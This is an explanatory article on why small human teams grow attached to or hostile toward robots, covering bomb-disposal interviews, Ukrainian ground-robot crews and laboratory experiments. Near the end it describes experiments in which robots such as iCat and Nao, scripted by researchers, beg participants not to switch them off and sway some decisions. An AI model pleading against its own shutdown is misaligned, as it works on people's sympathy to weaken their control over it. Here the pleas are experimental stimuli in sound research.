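# Attachment and Hostility Toward Robots and AI Agents in Small Human Teams

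## Robots in small teams and how they are studied

Small teams in bomb disposal, hospitals, factories and offices now work alongside robots, and team members often respond to them as more than equipment. Some grow fond of a particular robot, protect it and mourn its loss, while others complain about robots, obstruct them or damage them. Researchers in human-robot interaction, a field that combines robotics with psychology and the study of organisations, study these responses. For decades they looked mainly at one person with one robot. Studies of robots in groups came later, and there is still little research on adult teams at work.

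Teams' responses to robots range from affection to resentment. Armstrong reports in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that American bomb-disposal technicians told the researcher Julie Carpenter they had held a funeral for a destroyed robot. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) describes a hospital where staff on the medical units resented a delivery robot that the post-partum unit accepted. The sophistication of the machines does not explain the contrast, since an operator drove the bomb-disposal robot by remote control while the delivery robot ran on its own. These cases raise the questions of what leads a team to become attached to one robot and hostile to another, and whether either response changes the team's decisions, closeness and performance.

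### Terms

A robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world, whether it runs itself or a person controls it. A teleoperated robot is one that an operator controls from a distance, as with most bomb-disposal robots. An AI agent is software with no body that uses its own tools to pursue a task over many steps.

*Robots in Groups and Teams* (Sebo, Stoll and colleagues, 2020), the main review of the field, defines a team as two or more people who share a goal, depend on each other's work and interact socially. It counts a pair as a group but notes that some researchers do not. The definition covers only the people and does not assume that the robot is a member.

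Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular robot or agent, so that losing or replacing it matters to the person. A technician who is angry about losing an expensive machine but content with an identical replacement is not attached in this sense. Hostility is negative conduct toward a robot or agent, from complaint and obstruction to abuse (insults or physical mistreatment). Attachment is a feeling that researchers have to infer from what people say and do, while hostility is conduct that an observer can record, so the two are not exact opposites.

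Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It can accompany attachment or hostility. For example, a technician who calls a faulty robot stubborn is anthropomorphising it, as is one who calls a reliable robot brave. Cohesion is how close team members feel to each other, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.

### Social habits toward machines

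Armstrong writes that all 23 bomb-disposal personnel Carpenter interviewed defined the robot as a mechanical tool, but that their answers suggested they sometimes treated it like a human or a pet.

The best-known explanation for this mismatch is the theory of computers as social actors, which Clifford Nass and others developed from experiments with ordinary computers. According to the theory, people have social habits, such as politeness, that a machine can trigger with a cue such as speaking, taking turns, or filling a role that a person usually fills. People then follow the habit without considering whether it suits a machine, and they need not believe that the machine is human. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon reported, in a passage that Sebo and colleagues quote, that no participant in their many studies had ever said that a computer should be treated as a person.

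If the theory is right, people's stated beliefs about what a robot is will not predict how they treat it. The theory accounts for social behaviour in general but does not predict whether that behaviour will be friendly, since contempt and exclusion are social habits too. Sebo and colleagues point out that it also does not explain how people make sense of a robot as a member of a group. The theory does not address how much a body matters either. Sebo and colleagues cite studies in which people complied more with physically present robots, learned more from them and preferred them to agents without a body, so findings about robots may not apply to software.

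People also behave differently toward a robot when they are with other people. In one experiment that Sebo and colleagues describe, university students who did not know they were being studied were three times as likely to let a robot in and out of their restricted dormitory when they were in a group as when they were alone. Groups can also be less accommodating. Pairs playing a game against a robot competed harder and cooperated less than individuals did, and groups of three showed more greed toward robots. Sebo and colleagues attribute this to people treating the other humans as their ingroup and the robot as an outsider. A result from one person and one robot may therefore not hold in a team, or may even reverse.

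### A model of how a robot affects a team

Most research on robots in teams uses a model from the study of human work groups, which Joseph McGrath proposed in 1964 and Richard Hackman and Charles Morris adapted in 1975. The model divides teamwork into inputs, process and outcomes. Its central assumption is that inputs affect performance through the process, meaning the members' interactions with one another.

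In Sebo and colleagues' version for teams with robots, the inputs include the robot's behavior, appearance and role (leader, peer or follower). They also include the people's skills, attitudes and personalities, the group's size and type, the task, the rewards and the level of stress. The process is all the observable interaction among people and robots between two points in time. The outcomes include speed, errors and quality of work, as well as what members come to think of the robot and of each other.

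When a robotic microphone swivels during a three-person discussion and the members then share the talking more evenly, the movement is an input, the more even talking is a change in process, and the decision they reach is the outcome. To show that the microphone improved the decision, a researcher has to establish that the movement changed the talk and that this change produced a better decision. Similarly, evidence that a technician is attached to a robot does not by itself show whether the team clears bombs more slowly.

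Critics object that the model is static, whereas real teams repeat their tasks and the result of one job shapes the next. Weisswange, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Social Mediation through Robots*, accept the criticism and add a loop from outcomes back to inputs. You and Robert, in *Teaming Up with Robots*, build their framework around such loops and, unusually, include teleoperated robots in it. They treat emotional attachment, along with trust and cohesion, as a state through which inputs take effect. They define attachment loosely as an affective reaction toward robots or other humans, which would include a passing liking as well as a lasting bond.

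You and Robert treat cohesion as a step toward performance, whereas Weisswange and colleagues treat it as an outcome in its own right because it carries over from one group activity to the next. This disagreement affects how to read later results. If a robot makes team members feel closer, the experiment has reached its goal by Weisswange and colleagues' standard, but by You and Robert's, researchers must also show that the team performed better. *A Systematic Literature Review on Human-Agent Teaming with Insights into Multi-Agent Interactions* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar framework of inputs, mediators and outputs to organize studies of people who work with several agents at once.

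### What each method can show

Interviews are the natural way to learn what a robot means to the people who use it. They bring out names, jokes, grief and irritation that performance records do not contain, and they let the researcher follow up unexpected answers. But interviewees are reporting on their own conduct. The technicians Carpenter interviewed said that the chance of losing a robot did not affect their decision to send it into danger. Their answers are evidence of what they believe about themselves, or of what they think a professional ought to say, but Carpenter would have needed records of the decisions to check the claim.

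Field observation shows how people behave toward robots. Mutlu and Forlizzi used ethnography, the prolonged observation of people at their ordinary work, which let them compare responses to one robot across the units of one hospital. In *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012) studied a workplace where a robot delivered snacks and employees met it repeatedly, both alone and with others. Little earlier research had followed that kind of repeated contact. Observers cannot see people's motives, a limit that Oliveira and colleagues (2021) stress in *Human-Robot Interaction in Groups*. Isolating a cause is also difficult, because two hospital units differ in workload, staffing and layout at once.

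To test causes, experimenters assign teams at random to conditions that differ in one respect, so that any difference in the results must come from that respect or from chance. Two kinds of staging make this possible with teams. In one, a confederate, who poses as a participant but follows the experimenter's instructions, can insult a teammate or mistreat a robot at the same moment in every session, whereas a researcher in the field might wait months for such an event. In the other, called the "Wizard of Oz" method, a hidden person controls some or all of what the robot does while participants believe it acts by itself.

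*Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) gives a recent example from medical emergency training. Two physician assistants steered a robotic cart from a touchscreen tablet concealed behind it, and used either blinking lights or speech to help participants find objects. The clinicians' expertise let the researchers test what they called ideal robot behaviour. It also limits the study's conclusions, because the team was responding to the clinicians' good judgment rather than the robot's.

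Experiments with this control are usually short and have low stakes. Strangers who meet a robot for an hour have no shared history with it and nothing to lose if it breaks. Such an experiment can capture a first reaction, or a bond the experimenter has deliberately induced, but it will miss affection or resentment that takes months to form. Oliveira and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure, since questionnaires, the cheapest and most familiar tool, lack nuance and can produce biased data if unvalidated.

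### The size and limits of the evidence

Sebo and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2019 and found 103 papers, containing 101 distinct studies, on robots that interact with two or more people at once. In the experiments among them, the median condition had only 12 groups (range 1 to 373), and 28% of the experiments had five or fewer groups per condition.

The sample size that matters is the number of groups, because teammates influence each other and their answers are not independent. By the standard calculation, an experiment with 12 groups in each of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. Detecting half a standard deviation with the same chance would take about 64 groups per condition. So when a study of typical size finds no effect, there may still be a moderate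 one, and when it finds an effect, its estimate of the size is likely to be too high.

Most of the experiments also consisted of a single session. Sebo and colleagues give the share as 79% in one place and 75% in another. The exceptions include a study in which a robot spent 45 sessions over five months in a preschool classroom.

Of the 101 studies, 57.4% took place in the field, a far higher share than is usual in human-robot interaction research. But many of these field studies were in museums, shopping malls, schools and care homes, and the groups were often loose gatherings of passers-by. Schoolchildren feature in about twice as many studies as adults in workplaces and people at home combined. The robots are unrepresentative too. In 83% of the studies the robot had a head and eyes, whereas the bomb-disposal robots that Carpenter's technicians used looked like neither a person nor an animal.

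The most serious gap in the review by Sebo and colleagues is its exclusion of bomb-disposal robots, which are the subject of the best-known cases of attachment. The review included only robots that were autonomous or that participants perceived as autonomous. It left out remote-controlled machines, such as rovers, rescue robots, drones and surgical robots, because Sebo and colleagues considered them more tools than agents. Robots with hidden operators, used in about a third of the studies, still qualified, but those with visible operators did not. This rule makes sense for a review of how robots influence groups by their own behaviour.

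In a later review, Weisswange and colleagues examined 1,633 publications and found 89 distinct ideas for how a robot might deliberately improve the way people interact, which they sorted into 11 approaches. The amount of work has clearly grown, but the review does not focus on how the group comes to feel about the robot.

*Social Group Human-Robot Interaction* (Nigro, Akinrintoyo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 technical papers from 2015 to mid-2024. In 82% of the studies on autonomous robots, the robot dealt with only two or three people, and 65% of the studies with physical robots took place in laboratories. Nigro and colleagues selected papers that solved a computing problem, and such work tends to start in a laboratory, so the contrast with the 57.4% in the field that Sebo and colleagues found does not show that researchers are moving away from field studies.

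The newest of these reviews, *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues, 2026), covers 63 studies, published between 2009 and 2025, of robots that start an interaction without waiting for a command. In 60.3% of the studies, the robot treated the people present as separate individuals. In 46%, it used at least one property of the group, such as who had been speaking and for how long; four studies did both. Nearly all of the group-aware designs applied once the robot was already part of the conversation. None covered how a robot should join people who were already together, even though people approached by a robot tend to exchange glances and decide among themselves whether to respond. A robot that singles out one person can make the others feel uncomfortable or excluded, so some irritation with robots in groups may come from designs made for a single user.

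None of these later reviews focuses mainly on attachment or hostility. Nigro and colleagues again included only studies of robots that were at least partly autonomous, except where a study used data from a hidden operator to solve a technical problem. The evidence on bomb-disposal teams therefore still consists mostly of interviews and service members' stories.

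## How bomb-disposal technicians become attached to their robots

The fullest of these interview studies is *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013), a doctoral dissertation in education. Carpenter asked 23 American military bomb-disposal technicians about the robots they used every day. Many spoke of their robot as a part of themselves and at times treated it like a pet or a person, although several rejected the idea that they were attached to it. Carpenter later turned the research into a book, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (2016).

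### The team and its robot

A bomb-disposal team in the American forces usually has three to eight members, depending on the service branch and the mission. The team disarms or disposes of explosives, including the homemade bombs that caused more than 70% of American combat casualties in Iraq in 2007. The people who plant these bombs often watch the team at work and set the device off when it will do the most harm.

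Most military units leave decisions to the commander, but in bomb disposal, team members give their views during the mission before the Team Leader decides. If the robot cannot do the job, the Team Leader may have to put on a protective suit and walk up to the bomb.

The robot is meant to spare the leader that walk. It is a tracked or wheeled vehicle with an arm and cameras, and the operator steers it by watching the video. It can scout a road, inspect a vehicle, pull a device apart or place a charge beside it. If the robot gets stuck or loses its radio link, someone may have to go into the danger area to fetch it.

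Technicians learn most of their robot skills on the job. Their initial training takes about ten months on average but includes little hands-on practice with robots, so some technicians build obstacle courses in quiet periods to get more. On an ordinary day, an operator may spend from a few minutes to many hours with the robot, including missions, exercises and maintenance, while other team members may never drive it.

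### How Carpenter studied them

Carpenter recruited participants in 2011 through Facebook and LinkedIn, e-mails to military units, and fliers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee houses near bases. Word of mouth, which began with a contact in the local bomb-disposal community, worked best. All 23 participants were bomb-disposal personnel, although Carpenter had not required this. The 22 men and one woman were 22 to 49 years old and had served for 13 years on average. Fifteen were in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps.

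Each session lasted about an hour. Participants answered a questionnaire and then talked with Carpenter for about 40 minutes, nine in person and 14 over Skype. She asked about their training, how they divided tasks with the robot, and how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She asked them to define "robot" in the questionnaire and again at the end of the interview, so that they could revise their definition after talking about their own machines.

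Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student then read the transcripts separately and labelled passages by topic. They started with 38 labels, drawn partly from earlier research on human-robot teams, and revised them as they compared their readings and grouped the passages into themes. Two serving technicians reviewed the results. One, whom Carpenter calls Jeremy (all names are pseudonyms), asked her to soften a remark that "you always have problems" with robots by saying instead that you can have problems.

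This method can show what kinds of response exist but not how common they are. Carpenter does not report how many participants named a robot or grieved for one, and acquaintances who recruit one another may share habits that other units lack. The recruitment notices described the research as a study of "human-robot teamwork", which may have encouraged some participants to talk about the robot as a teammate. Carpenter did not observe any missions, and she acknowledges that 23 people are too few to represent the profession or to compare the service branches.

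### What technicians expect of each other

Carpenter had not prepared a question about what makes a good teammate, but participants kept raising the subject. She grouped their answers into a "Human-Human Interaction Model" made up of shared beliefs, values and strategies.

The technicians believed their work was unusual and few people could do it. About half of trainees fail the course, and several participants traced their loyalty to one another to getting through it. They valued the profession as a family, and one veteran, Simon, considered anyone who wore the bomb-disposal patch a relative, including people he had never met.

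To work under pressure, the technicians set fear aside until the job was over. They described each step to their teammates before touching a device, and afterwards they reviewed the mission together and asked what they could have done better. Leon, a Navy technician, explained that each person knows certain kinds of explosives well and that the others defer to whoever knows most.

Participants rarely extended any of this to robots, and whatever affection they felt, they did not treat a robot as a full colleague. Their robots could not offer a second opinion or learn from criticism in a debriefing. Initiative, which technicians want from each other, could even be a fault in a robot. Omar did not mind if a robot flipped over, but he did not want it to right itself until he told it to. Carpenter suggests that technicians may think of robots as tools partly because robots cannot return a social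 signal.

### The Robot Accommodation Dilemma

Carpenter calls the way technicians treated their robots the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma", which covers two tensions. Technicians depended on robots for their safety while knowing that the robots often failed. They also defined robots as mechanical while treating them in ways that people usually reserve for living things or for their own bodies.

The technicians repeatedly described their robots failing. Aaron, an Army technician, said that if his team felt anything toward a robot, "it would be anger and frustration". His robots lost radio contact and sometimes spun in circles for no reason he could find. Sarah described losing the video for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot was facing. Mino never had much confidence in one robot, which ran out of battery or swerved into walls. Jeremy liked robots a lot, but complained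 that the tube for setting off a charge could tangle in the machine, and someone would have to walk out and free it.

These complaints and the affection are both part of depending on a robot. A technician who relies on a robot to keep them away from a bomb has good reason to be fond of it when it works and furious when it fails. Carpenter's participants were angry about particular failures but still agreed that a team should send a robot instead of a person whenever possible.

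The second tension took three forms, in which operators saw the robot as part of themselves, as a pet or mascot, or as something like a person. David gave the clearest example of self-extension, the experience of an object as part of oneself, when he called the robot "an extension of my hands". When Carpenter asked Jed, a Navy Team Leader, to design the perfect bomb-disposal robot, he described a remote-controlled copy of himself with all his abilities. To explain this, Carpenter cites Russell Belk, a consumer researcher who argued that people extend their sense of self into things they control, make or alter. She also cites an experiment by Groom and colleagues which suggests that people do this more readily with robots that look less human. That would fit bomb-disposal robots, which look like small vehicles.

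Carpenter treats all three forms as emotional attachment, but technicians probably respond differently to losing a robot depending on the form. A technician who thinks of the robot as a pair of hands has lost an ability, which an identical machine should restore. A technician who thinks of the robot as a pet called Fido may not accept an identical machine as Fido, and of the two, only this technician is attached in the strict sense.

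### From maintenance to loss

The stories Carpenter collected suggest how a bond develops, but their order is partly an inference because she interviewed each person once and did not follow any team over time.

Attachment starts with upkeep, such as charging the batteries, washing off dirt and storing the robot where nothing will damage it. Wade, an Army technician, looked after the robot Fido as carefully as he looked after his team. His care began as self-preservation, because if anything happened to the robot, "it was your turn". Jed said he also maintained his robot so that it would do what he needed, and that his affection grew over time.

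Operators who use one robot every day also learn its quirks. Brady, an Army sergeant, said that each robot had its own, such as looser or tighter controls. After four months with one, he did not want to lose it, because he would "have to learn a whole new robot". This is a practical reason to value one robot over another of the same model, much as a driver may value a familiar car.

The robot also comes to reflect its driver. Simon said that a team could tell an operator's attitude from the way the robot worked, since people solve problems differently and the robot carries out their choices. He added that technicians said this with some humour. Edison, an operator on Wade's team, named his robot Ed and wrote the name on its arm. In a 2010 Army recruitment video that Carpenter describes, a sergeant on a three-man team introduced the robot as the fourth member, and a colleague called it "mini-Dean"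 after its driver, Sergeant Dean.

Other names made the robot a separate character. Brady's team called theirs Elly, and he coaxed her aloud while taking explosives apart. Connor's team named every robot it had, often after film stars and musicians, and voted on the names. Not every team named its robots. Jed had served with a younger team that did and an older one in which the idea never came up.

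Danger makes caring for the robot and naming it mean more. The robot goes where a person would otherwise have gone, while the operator watches on a screen. Jed could not think of such a machine as he would a hammer or a wrench. It moved, or seemed to move, on its own, and it did work that could have killed him. According to Carpenter, participants described robots in human terms but did not describe their other everyday equipment that way.

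The feelings were clearest when a robot was destroyed. Jed described a rush of them. He was angry that someone had blown up his robot and that he was now a step closer to having to leave the truck himself, a little melancholy about a machine that had "given its life" for him, and glad that it was the robot and not the team. He ended by saying, "Poor little fella." Ben, an Air Force technician, also described a sense of loss, but said it was nowhere near what he felt when a friend was wounded.

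Not everyone who was fond of a robot mourned it. Brady, who had talked to Elly and called the robots almost part of the family, did not think he would miss a specific robot, because the team had spares. When an explosion destroyed Connor's robot Danielle, he took it for granted that the team needed a replacement. The dissertation gives good evidence that technicians grew fond of robots and spoke of them as living things, but much less evidence that they could not accept a substitute.

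Carpenter also summarises a much larger survey from 2012, in which Kolb questioned 746 soldiers online and compared the bonds people form with robots in combat to those they form with each other. The survey did not establish that soldiers become attached to robots, though Kolb thought the stress of combat might help a bond to begin.

### The causes technicians named

Participants attributed their behaviour to loneliness, boredom, humour, the operator's age, the team's mood, time spent with one robot and seeing the robot as an extension of themselves. Several of these could apply at once. Toward the end of Connor's tour, his three-man team slept in its truck outside the base five or six nights a week, with the robot in the aisle between them. The youngest called it Danielle so he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". The story involves loneliness, youth, humour and long hours with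 one robot, but it doesn't show which mattered most.

When Carpenter asked why some robots were "he" and others "she", Jed said the married men's robots had been male and the single men's female, though he had known only two single operators. Carpenter connects such remarks with research by Epley and colleagues, who proposed that lonely people sometimes make up for a lack of company by attributing human qualities to things, including machines. This is plausible for soldiers far from home, but Carpenter did not measure the technicians' loneliness.

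The effect of time spent with one robot is also hard to isolate. A robot that has lasted for months has also done more dangerous work, needed more cleaning and become the subject of more stories, and any of these might create affection.

In the Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Professor of Robot Love*, Carpenter offered her own explanation, which is that the robot has a body, moves, and does tasks that resemble those of a person or an animal. Bomb-disposal robots have no face or voice, and nobody designed them to prompt a social response. If Carpenter is right, movement and a dangerous job can be enough for technicians to become attached to a robot.

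### Jokes, rituals and the funeral story

Naming a robot is weak evidence of a bond with it, since people also name cars, boats and rifles. Carpenter cites a study in which about two-thirds of participants had named their robot vacuum cleaner. The technicians treated naming lightly. Connor said it was mostly "a way to be funny and keep our morale up".

When Carpenter's technicians named a robot or called it a teammate, they generally did so deliberately and as a joke. This is a difficulty for the theory of computers as social actors, which holds that people follow social habits toward machines without thinking about it. The theory may still explain some of their behavior, such as slipping into "he" or "she", but it does not account well for a team voting on its robot's name.

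A joke can also express real feeling. Jed said his teams talked through a mission once everyone was safely back. They started laughing and teasing each other after they understood what had happened, and he thought this kept people going through hard times. Ben described similar teasing in Iraq. After a bomb destroyed a friend's robot, the team brought the pieces back to base, and the next day a sign appeared with the operator's name and the words "Why did you kill me?" The sign marked the loss of the robot, but it was mainly a way to tease its operator. It may have worked as a ritual for the team whether or not anyone was grieving.

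Funerals for robots are the best-known part of the research and the least documented. The dissertation's findings and discussion chapters do not mention any. The story comes from Carpenter's remark, reported by Armstrong in the university's press release, that technicians would call a lost robot a "poor little guy" or mention a funeral. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) quoted the same words from Carpenter, and Harper's printed the remark without naming her. All three publications repeat one statement, so they do not confirm each other.

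The transcripts clearly support the first half of the remark, since Jed says almost the same thing in them. There is no published account of who attended the funerals, what they did there or whether they were serious. Bomb-disposal units have solemn ways of remembering their dead, including a memorial wall in Florida and online obituaries. A funeral for a robot could have been a parody of these customs, a sincere use of them or something in between. The stories people repeat online give no unit, date or witness, so they can't be used to tell which it was. Harper's also introduced the remark by stating that soldiers "were growing too attached" to their robots, which Carpenter's interviews do not show.

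### Robot crews in Ukraine

Ground robots have become common in war since Carpenter's interviews. According to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 of them to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports 31,398 missions in October 2026. Most of the crews in recent reports haul supplies and evacuate the wounded rather than disarm bombs, but they also drive a robot from a distance so that a person does not have to go. The accounts of how these crews feel about their robots come from journalists, who usually quote one soldier or commander from a unit and did not ask the questions Carpenter asked.

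Some of the language is even warmer than her technicians'. In United24 Media's *How Ukrainian Soldiers and Their Drones Became the Frontline's Unstoppable Duo*, a soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade with the call sign Bar calls the ground robots "our brothers-in-arms" and says that the unit never leaves its own behind. His unit plans to retrieve even robots that are beyond repair, often by sending another robot. In *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their "Wounded" Robot Comrade From the Frontline*, Litnarovych reports on footage of a different brigade recovering damaged machines. The words "wounded" and "comrade" come from the headline, so they aren't evidence of how the soldiers felt.

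Recovering a robot takes effort and can be dangerous, so it seems to be stronger evidence of attachment than talk, but a crew may also do it because it needs the machine. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walking several kilometres, under threat from attack drones, to rescue a robot that had stopped. The brigade was short of batteries and had more delivery requests than it could meet, and a crew in that position would want its robot back whether or not it was fond of it. Euromaidan Press's *Glovo on maxxed-out settings* reports that another brigade's robot company was building a machine to retrieve stranded robots and, at the same time, a small one to carry explosives and blow itself up, so the company evidently did not think of every robot as a comrade to bring home.

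Other soldiers talk about robots mainly as machines lost in place of people. A commander with the call sign Witcher told RBC-Ukraine, in *Steel instead of soldiers*, that his unit had lost 38 robots, "but that means 38 living people". In Frontliner's *Robotic warfare*, an operator called Hornet worked out the value of robots by comparing their cost with the cost to the state of losing a crew. Jed was similarly relieved to have lost a robot and not his team, but he also felt sorry for the robot. There is no sign of such sympathy in Witcher's remark or Hornet's comparison.

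The Ukrainian reports therefore agree with Carpenter that soldiers can value a robot as a replaceable tool and still speak of it as family. They add little evidence that soldiers become attached to one particular robot, and many crews may not keep a machine long enough for that to happen. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander says that robots near Kupiansk once lasted 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four because of drones and mines. But in the interview *UGV operator Vladyslav Martynov*, Martynov, who serves in another brigade, describes one robot that completed 70 missions in one spring and brought back nine wounded soldiers. If Carpenter's participants were right that time with one robot matters, Martynov's crew should be more attached to its robot than the crews near Kupiansk are to theirs. Interviews with both could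 test this.

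## Whether attachment changes the decision to risk a robot

A bomb-disposal robot protects its team only if the team is willing to lose it. An operator who has grown fond of a robot might keep it away from a bomb or take longer to send it in, and a teammate might then have to walk up to the bomb or wait near it. A team might also go into danger to retrieve a robot it could have left behind.

Attachment is a safety problem only if it changes what a team does with its robot in a way that puts people in more danger. Sadness after an explosion is not evidence of such a change. Jed felt sorry for his destroyed robot but was still glad that his team was safe.

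### The warning and the technicians' answers

In the opening pages of her dissertation, Carpenter raised the concern that attachment might affect operators' decisions, and she pointed to news stories about technicians bonding with their robots. She put it more strongly to Armstrong: "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." She was thinking partly of future robots, which the military wanted to make more like people or animals so that they could climb stairs and cross rough ground. An operator might come to treat such a robot like a pet or a partner.

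The technicians, however, denied that the risk to a robot swayed them. Rashad, an Army technician, said that teams use robots "because they're expendable". When Carpenter asked Brady whether danger to a robot had ever affected his decisions, he answered "yes and no", but the "yes" referred only to the trouble of learning a new machine. His team chose whatever put the fewest lives at risk. If they didn't know what pulling on part of a device would do, they sent the robot to pull it, since losing the robot was "much better than a human being".

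Carpenter's warning was a prediction that her interviews did not support. She acknowledged that she had less information on whether operators' feelings influenced their decisions, and recommended further research. Some press coverage treated the prediction as a finding. PBS NewsHour presented the idea that empathy for robots could affect battlefield outcomes as Carpenter's "conclusion", quoted her warning and left out the technicians' denial. *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) cites the dissertation more carefully, for the claims that people form attachments to robots and that empathy may influence how they react to them. Citing the dissertation as evidence that technicians were reluctant to deploy their robots reverses its finding.

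There is some reason to believe the technicians, who described setting their emotions aside during a mission. People who can do that with fear for their own lives can presumably do it with fondness for a machine. But an operator concentrating on a bomb is not watching his own motives. He may not notice that he has studied the device for an extra minute, or he may attribute the delay to caution. Admitting to it would also mean admitting that he had exposed his teammates to danger. Carpenter asked Brady whether he had felt an effect on his decisions, so Brady's answer could not reveal an influence he had not noticed.

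### How much reluctance would matter

A calculation with invented figures shows which decisions a fond operator might get wrong. Suppose a team considers a member's death 100 times as bad as losing a robot, and a device has a 10% chance of exploding when something approaches it. If losing a robot counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.1 from sending the robot and 10 from sending the Team Leader. The operator would have to value the robot at more than 100 times its real worth before sending the leader seemed better. Ordinary fondness is not that strong, so the technicians' denial is easy to accept when the choice is simply between a robot and a person.

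A small reluctance to risk the robot can matter when the options are closer. Suppose the robot has reached another device, and the operator can have it pull the device apart immediately, with a 20% chance of losing the robot. The team could instead spend 20 more minutes inspecting the device through the robot's cameras. That would reduce the chance of losing the robot to 5% but keep the team on an exposed road, with a 0.2% chance that an attack kills one of them.

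If the team has a spare robot, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.20. Inspecting first has an expected loss of 0.25 (0.05 for the robot and 0.20 for the team), so the team should act at once. But an operator who is fond of the robot may treat its loss as one and a half times as bad as it is. The expected loss then seems to be 0.30 for acting at once and 0.275 for inspecting first, so the operator chooses to inspect.

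| Situation | Cost of losing the robot | Expected loss: act at once | Expected loss: inspect first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare available, no attachment | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Act at once |
| Spare available, operator attached | 1.5 (as the operator feels it) | 0.30 | 0.275 | Inspect first (a mistake) |
| No spare available, no attachment | 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Inspect first (correct) |

Over 500 such decisions, the attached operator would save about 75 robots, but one more person would die on average. The team considers a death as bad as losing 100 robots, so by its own values this is a worse result. Yet the operator never refused to send a robot, and would probably describe the extra inspection as being thorough.

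In the last row of the table, the team has no spare robot and must wait two weeks for a replacement. If the robot is lost, the leader would have to approach five devices on foot during that time, each with a 0.2% chance of death. Those walks add an expected loss of 1 to the loss of 1 for the robot itself, for a total of 2. Inspecting first then becomes the right choice, even if the operator has no affection for the robot.

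An operator who holds a robot back out of attachment would look the same to an observer as one who does so because the robot is hard to replace. Records of teams holding robots back would therefore not show attachment unless they also showed how many robots each team had and how soon it could get another.

The result also depends on the danger to people. If the team considered a death as bad as losing 1,000 robots, the operator with a spare would have to overvalue the robot more than thirteenfold to make the same mistake. Modest attachment is therefore most likely to do harm when the robot is in considerable danger and people are in only slight danger.

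### When people refuse to harm a robot

In laboratory experiments that test whether people are reluctant to harm a robot, nearly everyone does it when an experimenter tells them to. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a puzzle game for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a moving face. The instructions warned that switching iCat off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off.

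People complied almost as often when told to hit a robot. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, studied 65 adults aged 18 to 83 who had spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. An experimenter handed each of them a metal mallet, told them to hit the robot hard on the head once, and stopped those who stood up to do it. Only three refused. In interviews afterwards, 37 said they had not wanted to hit Pepper but had thought it was an essential part of the experiment. One participant said they would have refused if Pepper had been the experimenter's own robot at home.

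People were more willing to spare a robot when they had a choice. In an experiment reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, planned a week's activities and played a question game with a small humanoid robot called Nao. A voice over loudspeakers then told them that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao cried out to 43 of them that it was scared and asked them not to. Thirteen of these people left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea.

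Some of those who left Nao on said that they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of pressing the wrong thing. Leaving the robot on also had no downside for them, whereas a technician who spares a robot may have to send a colleague in its place. The experiment shows that a robot's plea can change a decision when people have little reason to refuse it, but not that people would accept a risk to a teammate.

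Nao's friendliness made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. Horstmann and colleagues had the robot joke and talk about itself with some participants and stick to the task with others. People liked the friendly version better. Those who liked the robot more felt more stress after the decision but were not significantly more likely to leave it on. Similarly, some of the technicians said they felt bad about losing a robot but still sent it.

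The technicians' robots also could not plead. Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research, described in Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, found that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that simulates distress. Pitiful sounds, sad eyes and trembling arms can make people feel sorry for it. A tracked vehicle with an arm and cameras gives none of these signals, so findings about pleading robots probably overstate how reluctant its operator would be to risk it.

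### What a delay measures

Because so few people refuse, researchers often time how long participants take to comply. In the experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, people took 34.5 seconds on average to switch off an iCat that had been polite and given good advice in the game, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither polite nor helpful. Each condition had only 8 to 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues warn readers to treat the results with great care. They started timing when the experimenter gave the order, so the delay includes any time participants spent listening to the robot beg.

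Horstmann and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring the delay from the end of Nao's plea. People who heard the plea and still switched the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who heard none. Delays were longest when the machinelike version pleaded, averaging 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for the friendly version. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of a businesslike machine, which would mean that surprise caused much of the delay.

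Darling and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to what technicians do when they name a robot. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a toy that looks like an insect, and then strike it with a mallet. Some participants first read that the toy was called Frank, that he was friendly but easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about an unnamed object that had been around the laboratory for months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building, and the rest read nothing.

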